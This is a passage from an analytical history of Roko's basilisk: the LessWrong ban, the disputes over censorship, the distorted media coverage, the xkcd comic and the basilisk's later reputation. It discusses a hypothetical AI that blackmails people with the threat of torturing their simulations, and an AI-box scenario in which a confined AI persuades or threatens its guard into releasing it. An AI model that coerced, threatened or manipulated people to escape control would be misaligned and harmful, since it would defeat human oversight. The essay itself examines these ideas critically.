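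The post also probably had some upside. Roko meant it as a warning against building an AI on CEV. Houshalter, a LessWrong user, argued that if Roko believed in the danger, it was rational for him to do everything he could to stop people from building such an AI. Bensinger replied that the AI could not blackmail people who had never heard of the idea, so by Roko's own reasoning the warning created the risk. Roko could have made the case against a ruthlessly utilitarian AI with examples that put nobody in danger. This is a good criticism of how Roko argued, but a badly chosen warning can still have some value. Other users saw smaller benefits, such as a better understanding of decision theory, or being prepared for a confined AI that threatens to torture simulations of its guard unless the guard releases it. Researchers now openly study threats between AI agents, which they would hardly do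 if the whole subject were useless.

Suppose, though, that Yudkowsky was right and the benefit was zero. The expected harm is then the number of readers multiplied by the chance that the idea is dangerous and by the damage to each reader. However small that chance, deleting the post reduces the expected harm only if it reduces the number of readers, so an argument for deletion that ignores the probability of danger depends on whether deletion does that. With made-up figures, if 2,000 people would have read the post and forgotten it, but 200,000 hear of it because of the ban, the expected harm is a hundred times greater.

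The Oxford researcher had reached this conclusion by late 2010. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the idea was probably bad for the overwhelming majority of people who encountered it, though he called this estimate unstable. But he thought the deletion was a mistake whatever the merits of the idea, because it had led more people to read and think about the post. He considered deleting further comments "fairly futile".

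The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in "Information Hazards", his classification of the ways knowledge can do harm, that "in many cases, the best response is no response", and that one should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong users often posted silly extensions of the site's favourite ideas, and readers voted almost all of them down and ignored them. If Yudkowsky had left Roko's post up, readers might have ignored it too, with its rebuttals attached.

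Houshalter pointed out that this kind of hindsight is weak because people notice censorship only when it fails, so the basilisk may be the one case in a hundred that went wrong. He said that Reddit's moderators routinely remove comments without telling the people who wrote them, and that on one large forum a program had deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Lumifer, another user, doubted that active and reasonably intelligent people would fail to notice such treatment, and asked for evidence. Somebody cited a Reddit user who had gone three years without realising that nobody could see his posts. Lumifer replied that one extreme case is little evidence of what typically happens.

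Houshalter was right that the known failures are a biased sample. But all his examples are of silent removal, and Yudkowsky's deletion was about as conspicuous as it could have been. A private message to Roko might well have worked, since by December Roko also thought it unwise to spread the idea.

Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's account of his motives but not his handling of the post. He wrote that Yudkowsky should not have chastised Roko loudly in a public thread if it seemed plausible that somebody could repair Roko's argument. If it did not seem plausible, or stopped seeming so after more thought, then continuing the ban, which lasted five years, was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

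The policy was worst for the people it was supposed to protect. RationalWiki, which was hostile to LessWrong, mentioned the basilisk in its article on the site when almost nobody else was writing about it. Its editors began to receive emails from distressed LessWrong readers who wanted help with the idea and couldn't get it on LessWrong, because the moderators didn't allow discussion of it. The editors say this is why they gave the basilisk its own article, with a long section of advice and counterarguments.

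In a 2016 survey, current and former LessWrong users were asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. RationalWiki concedes that the respondents selected themselves, but takes the result as a sign of "ongoing concern". The question was whether people had ever been anxious, so the answers can't show that anyone still was. They also don't separate fear caused by Roko's argument from fear the ban caused by making the argument look dangerous.

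By August 2014 Yudkowsky had partly abandoned his own rule. He publicly explained one obstacle to the basilisk, though "with some reluctance" because someone might now see how to get around it. In November, however, he still told LessWrong users that, as far as official policy went, they should discuss the subject elsewhere.

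## The media story, the xkcd dispute and the end of the ban

The ban left outsiders to explain the basilisk to the public. An anonymous RationalWiki editor was the first to try, adding a paragraph to the wiki's article on LessWrong a few months after the deletion. The editor described an idea "so utterly Cuthulian" (a misspelt reference to H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu) that Yudkowsky had to censor it to keep his readers sane. Merely knowing about the idea supposedly made it more likely to come true, and the editor added, "Yes they really do believe that."

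According to Alignment Forum, the editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The line about knowledge making the danger real loosely but recognisably paraphrases what he had written in capitals. The word "they" was a mistake, because Yudkowsky's outburst was evidence only of his own fear, and most of the people who had answered Roko thought he was wrong.

RationalWiki's paragraph grew into a separate article, which for several years was the main source on the affair. Its editors became more careful in what they said about Yudkowsky himself. In June 2014 a user of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), most of which matches RationalWiki's wording. By then the story was that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but would not explain why. It still included readers in "serious psychological distress"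 and users trying to erase all trace of themselves so that no AI could copy them. The MetaFilter post's sentence about distress has an ellipsis after the word "ideas", where RationalWiki's article, at least in its later form, adds that people suffered even when they were "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". Omitting that clause makes the distress look like proof that these readers believed in the basilisk.

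### Slate and Business Insider

A month later, on 17 July 2014, the story reached a much larger audience through David Auerbach's Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In the subtitle, Slate asked why techno-futurists were "so freaked out" by the basilisk. Auerbach was more careful in the text, writing that Yudkowsky censored the subject because he thought the idea dangerous, not because he believed the basilisk existed or ever would. Yudkowsky gave a fairly similar explanation a few weeks later, when he wrote about fearing some unknown variant.

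Auerbach's claims about everyone else were less well supported. He asserted that "at least some of the LessWrong members" accepted all the premises, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He also repeated a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". In his version, anyone committed to TDT made the blackmail more likely just by thinking about it. He left out how much a person would first have to know about the AI, which became the main point of Yudkowsky's reply in August.

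Alignment Forum says that people who made this claim about LessWrong's users had cited no evidence except the moderation itself, though it concedes that the ban made good information hard to collect. It quotes Gwern, a long-standing user, who thought that "only a few" took the basilisk very seriously and found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people were so sure who was affected. Gwern's remark is only one insider's impression, but it supports a weak form of Auerbach's claim, since even a few people would count as "some of the members".

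Business Insider covered the basilisk in August and drew the moral that you had better help the robots improve the world, or they would kill you for getting in the way. The website Outer Places similarly said Roko claimed that everyone should work to appease an all-powerful AI, when he had concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

Rob Bensinger later blamed RationalWiki for this reversal. Its introduction had described the basilisk as "an argument used" to persuade people of certain ideas about the future or even get them to donate. Bensinger said nobody had ever cited an example of this use, and he suspected that other sites had repeated the claim until it looked well sourced. His explanation was a guess, and Business Insider is at least as likely to have relied on Slate, whose article had appeared only weeks before and also described an AI that blackmails people into helping it exist.

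Wikipedia's article on LessWrong once stated that, according to Yudkowsky, the post had given some readers nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited and found the claim in none of them. He thought it came from an *Observer* article that reported a rumour of a reader's breakdown, and that the rumour was a garbled version of Roko's sentence about the person with nightmares. But the claim is closer to Yudkowsky's deletion notice, and not very different from what he wrote there about psychological damage to readers.

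### The comic and Yudkowsky's reply

On 21 November 2014 Randall Munroe published *AI-Box Experiment*, the 1,450th strip of his webcomic xkcd. The title refers to a game in which Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI locked in a box and tried to persuade another person, by typing alone, to let him out. He won several times and never released the transcripts. In the comic, a man opens the box without any persuasion. The AI floats out as a small glowing star, says it liked the box and asks to go back. When the man refuses, it blazes up and shouts until he obeys.

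The comic's hover text contains a second joke, recorded in explain xkcd's *1450*, in which Munroe claims to be building an AI that would "eternally torment everyone who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". The page notes that this is the same threat as the basilisk, aimed at the other side. It also describes the belief that Yudkowsky had been demanding money to build Roko's AI as an "infamous misconception" and traces it to a wiki article, in a sentence marked "actual citation needed".

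Some LessWrong users enjoyed the comic. Others considered the AI-box problem serious and regretted that thousands of people would first hear of it alongside something they were told to laugh at.

Yudkowsky answered on r/xkcd, the comic's Reddit forum. According to a user in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, he wrote twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki although nobody there had brought it up. He accused its editors of false statements that seemed "either malicious or willfully ignorant". The moderators removed his comment under a rule that users must be nice. They told him that the comic had not mentioned RationalWiki and that he should not bring his "personal vendetta" into the forum. They also deleted most of the replies, but later restored much of the discussion, including an edited version of his comment.

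On LessWrong, Yudkowsky called the rule "a fine upstanding policy" and said it had led the moderator to delete most of the basilisk discussion. He did not mention there that his own comment had been part of that discussion. He said the LessWrong thread about the comic was still up because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it". He told users to generally take the subject elsewhere, but promised that in this case he would not ban anything r/xkcd would have allowed.

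V_V thought that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki, because his own ban had kept them from learning about it on LessWrong. Another user replied that someone who contributes to a problem can still object to it. The ban is a large part of the reason RationalWiki's mistakes went uncorrected for so long, though it did not excuse them.

### Copies of you

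The first false statement on Yudkowsky's list was RationalWiki's claim that, under TDT, punishing a copy or simulation of a person counts as punishing the actual person. Yudkowsky replied that TDT is "completely agnostic" about such questions. One LessWrong user thought it a huge exaggeration to call the statement malicious, and quoted LessWrong's own wiki and Roko's post in RationalWiki's defence. Others found the quotation from Roko's post misleadingly selective. TobyBartels concluded that Roko had only mentioned that one could reason this way. He thought RationalWiki was wrong, but not clearly malicious.

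Yudkowsky was right about the theory, as the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy shows. Suppose each player cares only about his own money and regards the copy as a stranger. TDT still recommends cooperating, because the two must make the same move and $10 is better than $1. Now suppose he counts the copy's money as his own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating brings the pair $20 and defecting brings $15. If the copy defects, cooperating brings $15 and defecting brings $2. Cooperating brings in more money in both cases, so even a causal decision theorist would do it, and the problem TDT solves hardly arises for people who already identify with their copies.

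Earlier descriptions of the theory fit this. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What program are you?*, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky called TDT a "solution-fragment" and said one of its advances was a better way to work out what would happen if an agent chose differently. The view about copies belongs to the study of personal identity. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states it as "You are the pattern, not the meat" and presents it as a confident guess about anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among possible observers.

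The mistake was still easy to make. Explanations of TDT often involve copies and simulations, and according to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky also believes that a copy of you is you. The site's editors had treated this belief as part of TDT. By 2021 their article covered the two under separate headings, but it now claimed that the basilisk was meaningless without this view of identity. That claim is too strong, because an AI that arrived soon enough could punish the original person.

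### What users wanted him to say

Many of Yudkowsky's admirers disliked his tone more than his arguments. One user wrote that his replies always came "tinged with a hint of outrage" and suggested that he try sounding amused and say that he had overreacted, that everyone else had overreacted to his overreaction, and that he had written many more sensible things since. The user also thought that answering every accusation in detail publicized them and made him look less than sorry.

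IlyaShpitser proposed a short message for everyone to repeat. It said that the deletion had been an overreaction, that it was also reasonable to remove something that made some people anxious, and that the silly story had a serious branch of decision theory behind it, much as Schrödinger's cat has quantum mechanics behind it. He asked why Yudkowsky kept mentioning "Newcomb-like problems" when perhaps ten people in the world really understood the term. Vaniver, a regular on the xkcd forums, liked the message enough to post it there. Someone else wanted MIRI to sell plush basilisks and cheerfully agree with anyone who said that LessWrong was terrified of them.

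Some people doubted that a better tone would help. Brillyant argued that if Yudkowsky joked, people would say he felt no remorse, and if he was serious, they would say he was taking it too seriously. Richard_Kennaway wanted him to state the facts and "damn the consequences".

Ishaan, a sympathetic LessWrong user, drafted an apology for Yudkowsky that had him admit he had believed in the threat, acted quickly and turned out to be wrong. TobyBartels pointed out that this was not what had happened. Ishaan had absorbed much the same story as the site's critics. This is better evidence against the ban than anything said about tone, because a more charming response on Reddit would not have given LessWrong's own members a reliable account to read.

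Several people asked for that. One searched Google for the basilisk and found RationalWiki's article at the top and nothing from Yudkowsky or LessWrong on the first page. He suggested a plain page on LessWrong's wiki, but had not written it himself because he expected other users to keep deleting it.

The same thread included a quieter dispute about the LessWrong group on Facebook, from which Yudkowsky had removed a number of people without warning a few months earlier. One of them reported that several, himself included, had discussed the Slate article. Yudkowsky explained that he had only just learned the group existed and had heard it was giving people terrible impressions, and that he had then deleted several posts and banned everyone he saw making stupid comments on them. The "hur hur basilisk mockery" crowd was among his targets, and he considered it a legitimate one.

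ChristianKl found the timing "awfully coincidental" and warned that banning people without telling them why is a good way to make enemies. Another banned member had wondered for months what he had done wrong, and asked whether he could do anything to get back in. ChristianKl's suspicion about the timing was partly right, since Yudkowsky admitted that mocking the basilisk was one of the reasons. But nobody in the thread showed that discussing the Slate article was enough to get someone banned.

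### The end of the ban

On 5 October 2015, Bensinger announced on LessWrong that the ban was no longer in effect and that the site's wiki now had a page about the basilisk, though moderators could still delete poor discussions of it. He put much of the blame for the myth on LessWrong's own moderation, which had kept users from explaining their views. To correct the myth, he wrote that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that Roko had intended it as a reason not to build the AI, not as an appeal for donations. He added that, despite the jokes, academic philosophers were actively debating the underlying question of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice.

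The best objection to the first correction came from a user called anon85, who agreed that essentially nobody accepted Roko's argument as he had presented it, but said that many users, including Yudkowsky, had found something along those lines plausible. Otherwise, anon85 argued, Yudkowsky would have said that there was no danger and left the post alone. Bensinger answered that LessWrong users hold unusual views about AI and decision theory, which critics are free to attack, but that this doesn't mean the users were panicking about blackmail from the future. He was right about this, but "rejected" is too simple a word for people who thought Roko was wrong and were still uneasy about the subject.

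Even Bensinger misstated the ban in the comments, saying that Yudkowsky had banned Roko. He corrected this at once when a reader reminded him that Yudkowsky had banned only the topic.

By 2021, RationalWiki acknowledged in its introduction that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considered the basilisk true, but insisted that they believed almost all of the argument's premises. More than five years after Bensinger's correction, it still described the argument as a reason to support such ideas financially.

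Bensinger had also complained that nobody knew how many users were worried, and the 2016 survey provided a partial count. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong's readers in general, but if they answered honestly, at least 142 of them had felt some anxiety that they did not attribute to a general habit of worrying. That is more than "only a few" suggests, though Gwern was talking about taking the idea very seriously and the survey question covered "any sort of anxiety". The survey did not measure belief in the argument, and RationalWiki's editors had noticed that people can be frightened by an idea they consider silly.

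### The later reputation

LessWrong was in decline by then, more because Yudkowsky and several of its other best-known writers had moved to personal blogs, Facebook and elsewhere than because of the basilisk. The 2016 survey was called the "Diaspora" survey because of these departures. A new team revived the site with new software in 2017, but the relaunch did not repair the damage to its reputation.

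In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treated the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought among people who do not consider themselves religious. She was struck that a community openly hostile to religion had produced an argument so much like Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God because the punishment for being wrong could be infinite. Bensinger had blamed part of the confusion on people's habit of interpreting strange ideas as the most similar religious ones. But Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020. He thought both arguments failed because one can imagine any number of other gods, or AIs, with the opposite demands.

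Singler's abstract uses "the Singularity" as a name for the AI, whereas Roko used the word for the event that would produce the AI. Her usage suits her thesis better because it makes the Singularity a god-like being rather than an event.

The basilisk became celebrity news the same year, when it emerged that the musician Grimes and Elon Musk had met through a joke about it. Grimes had already put a character called "Roccoco Basilisk" in a music video, a woman who is tortured for ever by an AI and is also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained the idea as a choice between helping to create the basilisk and risking the consequences. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* chose to help, joining an AI project so that its future rulers would spare him, but neither the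 show nor the article included Roko's own conclusion.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly", and acknowledges that it is unclear how seriously anyone took it. It is hard to say whether the mockery did LessWrong much harm. The Alignment Forum suggests that such a strange story may put off conventional computer scientists but attract people who like unorthodox ideas, though nobody seems to have counted either group.

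In 2014 IlyaShpitser expected the problem to go away within ten years, or shrink to "eccentric academics being eccentric", if MIRI published a lot of real work. It has not gone away. In November 2024 a reader of explain xkcd asked why Yudkowsky had banned the thought experiment, and in March 2025 another replied, "They took it too seriously, it seems."

The basilisk has also gained more serious associations. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article on it included a passage on the Zizians, a small breakaway group from the rationalist community that US authorities have linked to several killings. The passage quotes Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation closely tied to LessWrong. She said that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or death to everyone was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". This is a serious criticism from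 an insider, but the quoted words concern expectations about AI in general and do not mention Roko's argument.

The same article says that Yudkowsky called the basilisk "a genuinely dangerous thought" when Roko posted it. He did use the phrase, and an ordinary reader would take it to refer to Roko's idea, but the quotation leaves out the doubt he expressed in the same comment.

Critics of people who warn about AI have also used the basilisk in their arguments. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quoted Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who introduced it among the supposed powers of a "Super-AI" and called it an "unhinged" belief. Brown took his description from *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists. In that passage, Chivers explains what the basilisk threatens and why a perfect copy of your mind would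 count as you, but he does not say that anyone believes in the basilisk.
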